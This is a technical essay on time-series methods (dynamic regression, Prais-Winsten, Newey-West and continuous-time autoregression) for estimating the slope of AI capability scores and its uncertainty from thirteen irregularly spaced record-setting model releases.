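$$\alpha + \beta t_i = a + \rho\,\big(\alpha + \beta (t_i - h)\big) + c\,t_i.$$

The terms in $t_i$ must match on both sides, so $\beta = \rho\beta + c$, which gives the long-run slope

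$$\beta = \frac{c}{1-\rho}.$$

Both $c$ and $\rho$ are estimates, so the uncertainty of the ratio depends on the errors in each and on how those errors move together. The usual formula comes from the delta method, which treats the ratio as if it were a straight-line function of $c$ and $\rho$ near their estimated values:

$$SE(\hat\beta)^2 \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat c) + \hat\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\rho) + 2\hat\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat c,\hat\rho)}{(1-\hat\rho)^2}.$$

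### One lag on the thirteen releases

o1-mini has no predecessor in the series, so the regression has twelve observations. It estimates three coefficients, which leaves nine degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.26. As before, the results are new calculations from the scores that Epoch AI publishes:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag coefficient $\rho$ | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.59 to 0.99 |
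| Date coefficient $c$ (points a year) | 10.9 | 5.4 | −1.3 to 23.1 |
| Long-run slope $c/(1-\rho)$ (points a year) | 13.5 | 1.25 | 10.7 to 16.4 |

The long-run slope is much more precise than $c$ because the errors in $c$ and $\rho$ offset each other. The previous score rises almost as steadily as the date does, so the regression can barely separate their effects on the present score. If it overestimates one effect, it underestimates the other. In the formula, the two variance terms are 29.1 and 22.4 and the covariance term is −50.5, which sum to 1.0. Dividing by $0.80^2$ and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.25.

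The interval for the lag coefficient is so wide that it includes both strong alternation between good and bad luck and luck that hardly fades. Its upper end is just below 1, the value at which a shock lasts forever.

### Why the formula breaks down as the lag coefficient nears 1

The long-run slope divides by $1-\rho$, so a small error in $\rho$ matters enormously when $\rho$ is close to 1. We can see this by fixing $\rho$ at different values and estimating only the rest of the equation. Across the twelve observations, the present score rises by 13.9 points a year and the previous score by 15.3. The long-run slope for a given $\rho$ is therefore

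$$\frac{13.9 - 15.3\,\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho$ at 0.5, this is 12.5 points a year. At 0.9 it is 1.4, and at 0.95 it is −12.5, which would mean capabilities were falling fast. All three values of $\rho$ lie inside the 95% interval.

The delta method misses this because it uses only the slope's rate of change near the estimate of $\rho$, 0.20. There, raising $\rho$ by 0.1 lowers the slope by about 0.2 points a year. Raising $\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the slope by 12 points a year, but extrapolating from the rate near 0.20 gives a drop of only 1.5.

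Test inversion avoids the approximation by testing, for each candidate slope $\beta_0$, whether $c$ equals $\beta_0(1-\rho)$, which involves no division. The confidence interval contains every candidate that the test does not reject. With the same regression and the same multiplier of 2.26, the 95% interval runs from about −100 to 15.9 points a year. A slope of −100 is not credible. The interval is so wide because the regression cannot rule out values of $\rho$ close to 1, and at those values it gives almost no information about the slope.

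### Autoregressive errors: Cochrane-Orcutt and Prais-Winsten

An older method keeps the straight line and models only the deviations from it:

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta t_i + u_i, \qquad u_i = \rho\,u_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Subtracting $\rho$ times the previous release's equation removes the correlation:

$$y_i - \rho\,y_{i-1} = (1-\rho)\,\alpha + \beta\,(t_i - \rho\,t_{i-1}) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Fitting this by least squares is a form of generalized least squares (GLS), which transforms correlated data until the errors are independent. Donald Cochrane and Guy Orcutt proposed a way of doing it in 1949 when $\rho$ is unknown:

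1. Fit the ordinary line and keep its residuals.
2. Regress each residual on the one before to estimate $\rho$.
3. Use that estimate to transform the scores and dates as above.
4. Refit the line to the transformed data, and repeat the steps until the answers settle.

For evenly spaced dates, $t_{i-1}$ is $t_i$ minus a constant, so the transformed equation is the dynamic regression with its terms rearranged. Canjels and Watson (1994), in *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors*, point out that dividing $c$ by $1-\rho$ gives a standard version of the Cochrane-Orcutt slope. The dynamic regression therefore has the same weakness as Cochrane-Orcutt when $\rho$ is near 1. The transformed dates are then almost constant, so the regression can hardly separate the slope from the intercept. The slope estimate depends on whether the steps between scores grow or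 shrink, not on their average size.

Sigbert Prais and Christopher Winsten solved this in 1954 by keeping the first observation, which Cochrane-Orcutt drops. They multiply it by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ so that its error has the same variance as the others. This observation helps fix the height of the line, so the average step can determine the slope. Canjels and Watson simulated a trend with shocks that never fade and measured each method's error in units of the best possible estimator's standard error. The error exceeded two units about 20% of the time with Cochrane-Orcutt and about 5% with Prais-Winsten.

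The difference is just as clear on the thirteen releases. The table fixes the lag coefficient at several values and treats successive releases as one step apart, however long the gap between them:

| Assumed lag coefficient | Long-run slope, dynamic regression | Prais-Winsten slope | Prais-Winsten standard error | Prais-Winsten 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 14.2 | 0.63 | 12.8 to 15.6 |
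| 0.2 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 0.74 | 12.6 to 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 1.08 | 11.9 to 16.6 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 1.83 | 10.0 to 18.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 2.26 | 8.8 to 18.8 |
| 0.95 | −12.5 | 13.6 | 2.54 | 8.0 to 19.1 |

The Prais-Winsten slope hardly changes with $\rho$, so uncertainty about persistence affects the width of the interval and not its centre. This makes Prais-Winsten the better tool for this series, but it still needs a value for $\rho$. Using the estimate of 0.20 gives an interval only slightly wider than the naive one.

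Park and Mitchell (1979), in *Estimating the autocorrelated error model with trended data*, found the same pattern in simulations. With trended data, Prais-Winsten was much more efficient than Cochrane-Orcutt, but every method that had to estimate $\rho$ seriously understated the standard errors.

### The common-factor restriction

A line with autoregressive errors and a dynamic regression are the same model when time is the only regressor and the dates are evenly spaced. With any other regressor $x$, such as the computing power used in training, they differ. The line with autoregressive errors becomes

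$$y_i = \text{constant} + \rho\,y_{i-1} + \beta\,x_i - \rho\beta\,x_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i,$$

whereas a general dynamic regression gives the previous value of the regressor a coefficient of its own:

$$y_i = \text{constant} + \rho\,y_{i-1} + \beta_0\,x_i + \beta_1\,x_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i.$$

The two agree only if $\beta_1 = -\rho\beta_0$. This is called the common-factor restriction because it amounts to subtracting $\rho$ times the previous value from both the outcome and the regressor. It means $x$ has its full effect immediately and only the error fades gradually. If extra computing power raised scores over several releases as developers learned to use it, the restriction would be false, and autoregressive errors would be the wrong model.

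### The case for modelling the dynamics

For decades, many economists treated correlated residuals as a fault to repair. They fitted a static regression, tested the residuals for correlation and applied Cochrane-Orcutt if they found it. Hendry and Mizon (1978), in *Serial Correlation as a Convenient Simplification, not a Nuisance*, objected to this in a comment on a Bank of England study of the demand for money. They regarded autoregressive errors as a special case of a dynamic model. When the special case holds, it is convenient because it needs fewer coefficients, but an analyst should test the common-factor restriction that defines it before imposing it.

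Mizon (1995) made the case more bluntly in *A simple message for autocorrelation correctors: Don't*. He gave an example in which the errors really are first-order autoregressive and Cochrane-Orcutt still converges on the wrong answer. He advised starting with a general dynamic model of the observed variables and simplifying it only where the data allow.

McGuirk and Spanos (2004), in *Revisiting Error Autocorrelation Correction*, showed that the restriction requires, among other things, that past values of the outcome do not help predict the regressor. They consider this unrealistic for most economic data. They also simulated series of 25 observations with two regressors. When the restriction was false, a nominal 95% interval for one coefficient covered the true value 55% of the time with naive standard errors and 51% with Newey-West. When the restriction was true, coverage was 85% with naive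 standard errors and 80% with Newey-West. The interval from dynamic regression covered the true value about 93% of the time in both cases.

Baillie, Diebold and colleagues (2022), in *On Robust Inference in Time Series Regression*, extended the criticism to HAC standard errors, which they argue are badly suited to the slowly fading correlation of most economic data. They also argue that least squares can converge on the wrong coefficient in time series, that it wastes information even when it converges on the right one, and that its forecasts ignore the latest deviation from the fitted line. They propose a dynamic regression with lags of both the outcome and the regressors, using a standard criterion to choose the number of lags. They call it DURBIN, after the statistician James Durbin.

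Baillie and colleagues' simplest simulation is deliberately kind to least squares. The outcome equals the regressor plus an error, and the regressor and the error follow separate first-order autoregressions. The regressor's lag coefficient is 0.7, while the error's varies. With 50 observations and 10,000 simulated data sets, the nominal 95% intervals had these coverage rates:

| Method | Error's lag coefficient 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
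|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, naive | 95% | 89% | 83% | 76% | 65% |
| Newey-West, textbook bandwidth | 93% | 91% | 89% | 86% | 80% |
| Cosine estimator | 94% | 93% | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| Dynamic regression | 94% | 90% | 92% | 94% | 95% |

Dynamic regression does best when the correlation is strong. At a correlation of 0.9, it also estimates the coefficient far more precisely than least squares, whose mean squared error is 13 times as large. At 0.3, it does slightly worse than Newey-West because the selection criterion often leaves out a lag that belongs in the model.

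The other three designs break the assumptions that least squares needs. In the first, the regressor depends on past errors. In the second, the regressor and the error each depend on the other's past values. In the third, the true equation includes a lag of the outcome. With 200 observations, the textbook Newey-West interval had coverage of 2% in a version of the first design, 0% in the second and 34% in a version of the third, while coverage for dynamic regression stayed at about 95% in all three.

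### The case for HAC

Perron and González-Coya (2022) develop a GLS method in *Feasible GLS for Time Series Regression*, but they also list the usual reasons for preferring least squares. Economists generally believe that least squares is more robust and remains valid under weaker conditions on the regressors, and the gain in accuracy from GLS can be minor.

HAC standard errors grew out of a problem in which least squares does have this advantage. In 1980, Lars Hansen and Robert Hodrick tested whether forward exchange rates were unbiased forecasts of rates several periods later. Successive forecasts overlapped, so their errors were correlated. The usual GLS correction gave inconsistent estimates, so they kept least squares, which was consistent, and corrected its standard errors. Baillie and colleagues accept this history but argue that dynamic regression would have worked for this problem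 too.

The broader defence of HAC estimators is that the analyst doesn't have to describe the dynamics correctly. This matters for AI scores because they contain measurement error. Suppose that half of the variance around the trend is luck with a lag coefficient of 0.8, and the other half is independent measurement error. The correlation between neighbouring scores is then 0.4, and it fades slowly, to 0.32 at the next lag and 0.26 at the one after. A one-lag model that matched the 0.4 would imply 0.16 and 0.06. In a long series, its standard error for an average would be about a third too small. A HAC estimator with enough lags would account for the slow fading without the analyst specifying it. More lags would help the dynamic regression too. But measurement error creates a moving-average component, and Baillie and colleagues concede that their method may perform poorly in small samples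 when that component is strong.

Some of the disagreement is about which coefficient to estimate. In the design where the outcome depends on its own lag, Baillie and colleagues count an interval as correct if it contains the immediate effect of the regressor, holding the past fixed. Least squares estimates a different number, the overall association between the two variables. A HAC interval can therefore be accurate for that association and still have zero coverage by their criterion.

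### What remains when the only regressor is time

Most of the case against least squares applies when the regressor fluctuates and might respond to the outcome, but a calendar date does neither.

The argument about converging on the wrong coefficient barely applies when the regressor is time, because luck in AI development cannot change the calendar. For evenly spaced observations, the slope of the line and the long-run slope of the dynamic regression are the same quantity. The common-factor restriction then rules nothing out, because every combination of $a$, $c$ and $\rho$ with $\rho \neq 1$ corresponds to some straight line with autoregressive errors. Record-setting releases are a partial exception. An unusually high score makes the next record harder to set and so tends to delay it, so past scores help predict the next date in the series.

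The inefficiency of least squares also matters much less for a trend. Ulf Grenander and Murray Rosenblatt proved in 1957 that least squares estimates a trend as precisely as GLS in large samples if the errors are stationary, meaning that their behaviour stays the same over time and shocks fade. GLS gains precision by giving less weight to slow movements in the data, where correlated errors are largest, and more weight to fast ones. A trend consists entirely of slow movement, so GLS has little to reweight.

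The result covers only errors that fade well within the sample, but the loss of efficiency is modest even when they don't. Canjels and Watson report that least squares is 5/6 as efficient as the best estimator if shocks never fade, and about 75% as efficient in the worst case. On the thirteen actual dates, with one step per release, least squares is 89% efficient when the lag coefficient $\rho$ is 0.5 and 70% efficient when it is 0.9. Its standard error is therefore 6% and 20% larger, respectively, than with ideal weights, which require knowing $\rho$.

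The argument about forecasting still holds. If luck persists, the next score is likely to lie on the same side of the line as the last one, and a forecast from a static line doesn't use this information. The best forecast adds $\rho$ times the last deviation to the line, which reduces the variance of the forecast error by a fraction $\rho^2$. With $\rho$ at 0.2, the reduction is only 4%, whereas it would be 81% with $\rho$ at 0.9. Claude Fable 5 lies half a point above the line, so with $\rho$ at 0.2 the forecast for the next release rises by 0.1 points.

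The criticism of HAC standard errors also holds here, and it is even stronger for a short trend than in Baillie and colleagues' simulations because the fitted line absorbs so much of the correlated error. But dynamic regression is not a clear solution, because its accuracy depends on estimating $\rho$ well, and Baillie and colleagues' smallest sample is four times as large as this one. In one of their harder designs, its coverage was only 72% even with 50 observations, and reached 95% with 200.

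### Why the estimated lag coefficient is too low

Least squares underestimates persistence in short series. A lucky shock early in the series raises the scores that follow, and those higher scores pull up the fitted line. The later scores are then closer to the fitted line than to the true trend, so the shock seems to have faded faster than it did.

Leonid Hurwicz worked out the bias for very short series in 1950, and Maurice Kendall gave an approximation in 1954 for a model with an intercept: the estimate is too low by about $(1+3\rho)/n$ on average. A trend makes this worse, because the line can then tilt as well as shift. van Giersbergen (2004) showed that the part of the bias caused by fitting an intercept doubles when the model also has a trend, which gives

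$$E[\hat\rho] - \rho \approx -\frac{2+4\rho}{n}.$$

With twelve observations, the estimated lag coefficient would average about 0.17 if the true value were 0.5, and about 0.43 if it were 0.9. An estimate of 0.20 therefore suggests a true value of about 0.55. The approximation is rough for such a short series, but it implies a downward bias of about 0.35, which is larger than the estimate. Using 0.55 instead of 0.20 widens the Prais-Winsten interval from 12.6–15.9 to 11.7–16.8 points a year.

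This bias also affects HAC methods that use an autoregression. Sul, Phillips and Choi (2003), in *Prewhitening Bias in HAC Estimation*, examined its effect on prewhitened standard errors.

### Correcting the bias

Andrews (1991), in *Exactly Unbiased Estimation of First Order Autoregressive-Unit Root Models*, replaced the approximation with a correction that is exact when the errors are normal, including in models with a trend. The method is to calculate the median estimate that each possible true value of $\rho$ would produce in a series of the given length. The corrected estimate is the true value whose median matches the estimate obtained, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The same calculation with other percentiles gives an exact confidence interval.

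The correction can be large even for long series. Andrews and Chen (1994), in *Approximately Median-Unbiased Estimation of Autoregressive Models*, extended it to several lags and applied it to fourteen well-known American economic series. Most of the corrected estimates showed much more persistence than least squares had, and eight of the fourteen implied shocks that never fade. *Efficiency Tradeoffs in Estimating the Linear Trend Plus* suggests using this kind of corrected estimate in the Prais-Winsten formula for a trend.

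Another way to correct the estimate is the bootstrap. The analyst simulates many series from the fitted equation, re-estimates $\rho$ in each, and adds the average shortfall back to the original estimate. But the simulated series have the persistence of the original estimate, which was too low, so the correction can be too small. Bruce Hansen's grid bootstrap avoids this by simulating separately at each candidate value of $\rho$ and keeping the values compatible with the data, which is a form of test inversion. According to Crump (2008), its intervals have correct coverage in large samples whether or not persistence is high.

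To turn a better interval for $\rho$ into an interval for the slope, Canjels and Watson propose taking the highest value in the interval for $\rho$ and using the slope's standard error at that value, with the 5% risk of error split between the two steps. This protects against the highest persistence consistent with the data, but makes the intervals too wide when persistence is lower. They applied it to the growth of income per person in 128 countries, with at least 20 annual observations for each, and most of the intervals were wide. For the thirteen releases, a suitably corrected interval for $\rho$ would include 1, so the slope's standard error has to be calculated as if shocks never fade. The slope's interval is then about 6 to 21 points a year.

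### Choosing the number of lags

One lag may not be enough, but each extra lag removes one observation and adds one coefficient to estimate. With thirteen releases, a model with a trend and one lag has nine degrees of freedom. Two lags leave seven, three leave five and four leave three. Going from one lag to four raises the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval from 2.26 to 3.18.

The usual way to choose is an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and charges for every coefficient. The two that Baillie and colleagues use are

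$$\mathrm{AIC} = n\log(SSE) + 2k, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = n\log(SSE) + k\log n,$$

where $SSE$ is the sum of squared residuals and $k$ is the number of coefficients. The lower value wins, and the comparison has to use the same observations for every model. On the last twelve releases, the sum of squared residuals is 14.03 without a lag and 13.55 with one. The better fit lowers the first term by 0.42, while the extra coefficient costs 2 under AIC and 2.48 under BIC. Both criteria therefore choose no lags, which takes the analyst straight back to the ordinary line and its naive standard error.

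AIC and BIC would often drop the lag even if persistence were high. With a standard error of 0.35, the estimated lag coefficient must be above about 0.45 for AIC to keep the lag and above about 0.50 for BIC. The estimate is biased downward, so even a true value of 0.9 would produce an average estimate of only about 0.43. In a series this short, it is safer to decide in advance to use one lag and to report the Prais-Winsten interval for a range of lag coefficients. The interval is 11.9 to 16.6 points a year at 0.5 and 8.8 to 18.8 at 0.9.

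## What irregular release dates do to both methods

Newey-West standard errors and dynamic regression both measure the distance between observations by counting observations. This works for quarterly data, but the gaps between the thirteen record-setting releases range from 16 to 104 days. Measuring distance in days instead hardly changes the Newey-West standard error and widens the interval from a model of the correlation by about 15%. Filling the gaps with daily values is much worse, because it can shrink the interval to about a tenth of its proper width. If release dates depend on how good the models are, the slope itself can be wrong, and adjusting the standard error won't fix it.

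### One lag, twelve different gaps

o3 came out 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out 104 days after o1. Newey-West with two lags treats both pairs as immediate neighbours and gives each a weight of 2/3. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro are 107 days apart, nearly the same distance as the second pair, but they get no weight at all because two other record-setters came out between them.

In a dynamic regression, the varying gap becomes an omitted variable. Suppose that the deviations from the line follow $u_i = \rho u_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i$, with the same $\rho$ for every pair, and write $\Delta_i$ for the number of days since the previous release. Substituting $t_{i-1} = t_i - \Delta_i$ into the equation for the scores gives

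$$y_i = (1-\rho)\alpha + \rho\,y_{i-1} + (1-\rho)\beta\,t_i + \rho\beta\,\Delta_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The term $\rho\beta\Delta_i$ varies with the gap between releases. If the gaps were equal, it would be a constant and become part of the intercept. With $\rho$ at 0.5 and the fitted slope, it is 0.3 points for the 16-day gap and 2.0 points for the 104-day gap. That difference of 1.7 points is larger than the typical residual of 1.16. These and the other results for the thirteen releases are new calculations from Epoch AI's published scores.

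The omission also biases the slope, because the gaps shortened from an average of 65 days in the first half of the series to 41 in the second. The missing term therefore shrinks over time, and the regression attributes the shrinkage to the date. With $\rho$ fixed at 0.5, the dynamic regression gave a long-run slope of 12.5 points a year, and restoring the term raises it to 13.2. Prais-Winsten already includes the term, since it transforms the actual dates. But it applies one lag coefficient to all twelve gaps, which assumes that luck fades as much in 16 days as in 104.

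### Weighting pairs by calendar distance

The simplest repair for Newey-West is to let the weights depend on days:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(b)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j K\!\left(|t_i-t_j|/B\right) g_i\,g_j}{\left(\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2},\qquad K(z)=\max(0,\,1-z).$$

As before, $g_i$ is a release's centred date times its residual. $B$ is now a cut-off in days, and pairs of releases more than $B$ days apart get no weight. Like Newey-West's, the weights decrease linearly with the gap between releases and ensure that the estimated variance is never negative.

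The idea comes from work on dependence between places or firms, which have no natural order for counting lags. Timothy Conley's *GMM estimation with cross sectional dependence* (1999) describes the dependence between economic agents by the "economic distance" between them, without assuming a particular formula for it. According to *Robust Inference in Short Linear Panels with Fixed Effects with Endogenous Covariates*, Conley did make looser assumptions, that the process is stationary and that dependence fades with distance. For AI releases, stationarity would mean that two models released 30 days apart were as closely related in 2024 as in 2026.

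A cut-off of 160 days covers about three average gaps, the same span as Newey-West with two lags. It gives the pair Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 a weight of 0.90, and the pair o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a weight of 0.35. The standard error is 0.53 points a year, compared with 0.52 when lags are counted in releases. With cut-offs of 60 or 100 days, it is 0.56. All are below the naive standard error of 0.63.

Correcting the distances makes little difference because the main problem is that the fitted line still absorbs much of the deviation at both ends of the series. If the true deviations were independent, the variance estimate would average 54% of the true value in the calendar version with a 160-day cut-off, and 52% in the release-indexed version.

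### A daily grid with most cells empty

We can also treat the series as daily data with most of the days missing. Of the 636 days from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, 13 have a record-setting release. In 1963 the statistician Emanuel Parzen proposed handling gaps by "amplitude modulation", which means multiplying each day's value by 1 if it was observed and by 0 if it was not. In a regression, the zeros go into the products $g_i$ rather than the model scores, so an empty day adds nothing to any sum. Applying Newey-West to this daily series gives exactly the calendar-distance formula above.

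In *Nonparametric HAC Estimation for Time Series Data with Missing Observations* (2012), Datta and Du compared this method with ignoring the gaps, as release-indexed Newey-West does. They called the second approach equal spacing and proved that both are consistent. Equal spacing is consistent even though it gets the distances wrong, because as the bandwidth grows, both methods eventually give every pair of observations a weight close to 1, and the lag a pair was assigned to no longer matters.

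A third method, also derived from Parzen's work, divides each lag's sum by the number of pairs observed at that lag. It estimates the variance the complete series would have had, which is the wrong quantity for a standard error based on the observed part. The estimate can also be negative.

Datta and Du also simulated 100,000 series of 360 periods, deleted half of the observations at random and estimated the average. Converting their rejection rates to coverage of a nominal 95% interval gives:

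| Correlation between successive periods | Gaps ignored | Zeros in the gaps | Gaps interpolated | Complete series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 92% | 89% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 69% | 66% | 66% |

Ignoring the gaps worked best when correlation was strong. For the same number of lags, this gives every pair of observations at least as much weight, which reduces the downward bias. Losing half of the data even improved coverage, because the remaining observations were further apart and so less correlated. Interpolation did worst at every level of correlation.

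Rho and Vogelsang (2018), in *Heteroskedasticity Autocorrelation Robust Inference in Time Series Regressions with Missing Data*, extended the comparison to fixed-b multipliers, which account for noise in the variance estimate. If the analyst ignores the gaps, the usual multipliers remain valid in large samples. If the analyst puts zeros in the gaps, the right multiplier depends on where the gaps fall. In simulations with data missing for the two world wars, which left 24 annual observations, both methods worked about equally well. The case closest to thirteen releases had about 15 observations, left after deleting 70% of 50 periods at random. There, ignoring the gaps led to severe over-rejection, and zeros with bootstrapped multipliers did best.

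Rho and Vogelsang therefore advise putting zeros in the gaps and finding the multiplier with a bootstrap that keeps the observed dates fixed. But their theory doesn't cover a trend, because it requires a regressor whose average behaviour stays the same throughout the sample. The bootstrap could be adapted by simulating independent deviations on the thirteen dates. Since the variance estimate averages only 54% of the true variance, the multiplier would have to be about 2.7 even before allowing for noise in the estimate. The interval would then be at least as wide as the naive one and calibrated only for independent errors.

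### A correlation that fades with the calendar

For a model of the correlation, the natural repair is to let luck fade continuously. In a continuous-time first-order autoregression, the correlation between a release's deviation and the previous one is

$$\phi_i = e^{-\Delta_i/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets how slowly luck fades. If the correlation is 0.5 at 60 days, $\tau$ is 87 days. The correlation is then 0.83 across the 16-day gap and 0.30 across the 104-day gap. This is the half-life formula from earlier, now used to fit the line.

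The fitting method is generalized least squares. Baltagi and Wu (1999), in *Unequally Spaced Panel Data Regressions with AR(1) Disturbances*, give the transformation for uneven gaps. First subtract the part of each score that carries over from the previous release:

$$y_i-\phi_i y_{i-1} = \alpha(1-\phi_i)+\beta\,(t_i-\phi_i t_{i-1})+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_i)=\sigma^2(1-\phi_i^2).$$

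The new shocks $\varepsilon_i$ are independent, but their variances differ because more can change in 104 days than in 16. With the 60-day half-life, the variance is 31% of $\sigma^2$ for the short gap and 91% for the long one. Dividing each equation by $\sqrt{1-\phi_i^2}$ makes the variances equal. The first release stays untransformed, and ordinary least squares on the resulting data gives the slope.

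| Half-life of a deviation | Slope (points a year) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 14.4 | 1.24 | 11.7 to 17.1 |
| 180 days | 14.7 | 2.13 | 10.0 to 19.4 |

Prais-Winsten had a standard error of 1.08 with a lag coefficient of 0.5, which is comparable to the 60-day case, and 1.83 with a coefficient of 0.8, which is close to the 180-day case. Using the real gaps between releases therefore adds about 15% to the standard error in both cases.

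Most of the increase comes from the jump between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were released 16 days apart. If luck fades slowly, a jump that large in so short a time implies that shocks are generally large. The pair accounts for nearly a third of the weighted sum of squares at either half-life. Counting in releases ignores how short the gap was, so the jump looks less unusual. Measurement error could explain the jump instead, but this simple model doesn't allow for any.

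State-space methods do. *Time series regression with unequally spaced data* (2016) fits a regression whose errors combine a continuous-time autoregression with observational error, at arbitrary dates. It uses a Kalman filter, which works through the releases in order. Let $m_{i-1}$ be the current estimate of the luck and $P_{i-1}$ its variance. By the next release these have become

$$m_i^-=\phi_i\,m_{i-1},\qquad P_i^-=\phi_i^2P_{i-1}+\sigma^2(1-\phi_i^2).$$

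The filter then compares the new score with the forecast. It attributes a share $P_i^-/(P_i^-+r_i)$ of the surprise to luck and the rest to measurement error, which has variance $r_i$. The analyst computes the likelihood of the whole series from the sizes of the surprises and maximises it to estimate $\tau$ and the variances.

If half of the variance around the trend were measurement error, the correlation across the 16-day gap would be 0.42 instead of 0.83, and o3's jump would be much less surprising. The variance $r_i$ can also differ between models, which is useful for the ECI because its intervals are wider for recent releases. But this version treats the measurement errors as independent, while those in the ECI appear to be mostly shared.

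The simple continuous-time model can't produce negative correlation, so it can't describe a developer that alternates between releasing small and full-sized models. Higher-order versions can oscillate, and Harvey and Stock showed in *The Estimation of Higher-Order Continuous Time Autoregressive Models* how to estimate them from data with uneven intervals and measurement error. Free software such as R-universe's *Continuous Time Autoregressive Models* (2026) now fits them.

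The half-life must still be known. Baltagi and Wu estimate the correlation from pairs of observations in consecutive periods, and they warn that the estimator fails without such pairs. No two of the thirteen releases fall on consecutive days, so it fails on a daily grid. Maximum likelihood can use all the gaps, but thirteen residuals contain little information about the half-life. As with Prais-Winsten, it is sensible to report the interval for a range of half-lives.

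### Why daily values add no information

The gaps disappear if every day gets a value. Epoch AI builds two daily series in its April 2026 report on whether AI progress has accelerated. "Daily max" carries the record score forward until a better model arrives. "Daily interpolated" draws a straight line from each record to the next. Over the period spanned by the thirteen releases, each series has 636 values.

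Epoch has good reasons to interpolate daily series. When it compares curves by how well they predict later data, averaging over days avoids giving the most weight to periods with many releases, as averaging over releases would. Interpolation also keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, a problem Epoch describes. Epoch uses the series to check whether its rankings of the curves are robust, not to compute standard errors. To test how stable those rankings are, it removes contiguous blocks of 10% of the data points rather than single days, and it says this method does not provide rigorous confidence intervals.

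Anyone who fits a line to such a series and copies the standard error from the software will report an interval that is far too narrow. The interpolated values give a slope of 13.9 points a year with a naive standard error of 0.07, for a 95% interval of 13.8 to 14.0. Newey-West raises the standard error to 0.19 and widens the interval to 13.5 to 14.3, which is still far too narrow. The usual rule allows six lags for 636 observations, and in a daily series those lags cover only six days, about a ninth of the average gap between releases.

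We can check these against the simplest case, thirteen independent deviations. The slope through the interpolated values is still a weighted sum of thirteen scores, and its true standard error would be about 0.68. The naive interval would cover the true slope about 15% of the time and the Newey-West interval about 40%, even without real correlation between releases. A bandwidth of several months would improve coverage, but it would bring back the original problem of having only a few independent stretches of data.

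Carrying scores forward also weights each model by how long its record stood, so o1's score counts for 104 days and Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 16. Claude Fable 5's counts for one day if the series stops at its release. The slope fitted to this series is 14.7. A dynamic regression would also find very high persistence, since the score changes on only 12 of the 635 days after the first. That persistence comes from carrying scores forward, so it isn't evidence of how long luck in AI development lasts.

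### Same-day releases and clusters of models

The continuous-time model gives two AI models released on the same day a correlation of 1, so they should lie equally far from the trend line. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro together on 23 April 2026, and they scored 158.67 and 161.71. The correlation of 1 also makes the transformation divide by zero.

Epoch's series contains only the best model of each day. If it counted same-day models in order of score, five more would have set records: o1-preview, o4-mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Adding them lowers the naive standard error from 0.63 to 0.53, although all five are close relatives of a model already in the list. Keeping one model per day is a reasonable solution. Another is to include measurement error or model-specific luck in the covariance, so that the correlation between same-day models is high but below 1.

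Models from the same company are related, which suggests clustering the standard errors by developer. This allows any pattern of correlation within a developer and none between developers. The formula sums the products $g_i$ for each developer, squares each total and adds the squares. Clustering needs many clusters, and this series has only three, with ten releases from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The clustered standard error is 0.16 points a year, a quarter of the naive one. Because the thirteen products sum to zero, a cluster that contains most of them tends to have a small total, however correlated its models are.

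*Unequally Spaced Longitudinal Data with AR(1) Serial Correlation* (Jones and Boadi-Boateng, 1991) offers a better starting point. Applied here, its model would give each developer its own trend line, with deviations from that line that fade continuously over time. Estimating the model would require several releases from each developer, including ones that never set a record. The slope would describe a typical developer instead of the frontier. Developers also copy one another's methods, so their deviations are unlikely to be independent.

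### When the date depends on the score

All these methods assume that the timing of the observations is unrelated to the errors. Datta and Du state this as their first assumption, and Rho and Vogelsang also treat the missing dates as exogenous. Stata's manual says the Baltagi-Wu estimator is for "exogenously unbalanced" panels. More recent software, such as CRAN's *GMWMX*, also assumes that missingness is independent of the outcome. The assumption is reasonable when data are missing because of weekends or wars, but AI developers choose when to release a model and can see how good it is before they decide.

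If a developer keeps training until a model beats the record by a fixed margin, good luck brings the release forward instead of raising the score, so the randomness is in the dates. Ordinary least squares assumes the randomness is in the scores, and therefore underestimates the slope. If all the scatter were in the dates, the correct method would be to regress date on score and invert the slope, which gives 14.5 points a year instead of 14.2. The bias is small because the releases lie close to the line.

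Holding back weak models can do more harm. If developers always did this to the same extent, the line would be too high but its slope would be about right. The slope goes wrong if they become choosier. Suppose that selection added nothing to the average score in September 2024 and 2 points by June 2026. The fitted slope would then be about 1.2 points a year too high as an estimate of how fast the underlying technology improved. The residuals would show no sign of it, and a Newey-West, fixed-b or Prais-Winsten interval would simply be centred in the wrong place. (Someone who wants only the trend in released models can count this selection as part of the trend. The filter that keeps only record-setters adds a dependence between scores and dates even then.)

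Evaluators also influence which models appear in the data and when. METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, and it publishes a time horizon only once it has an estimate it can stand behind. It added Gemini 3 Pro to its page 11 weeks after the model's release, and GPT-5.4 after five weeks. Such delays do no lasting harm if they are unrelated to capability. But models with horizons above 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable measurements, are the hardest to measure and may be the most likely to be missing. They would also come at the end of the series, where scores affect the slope most.

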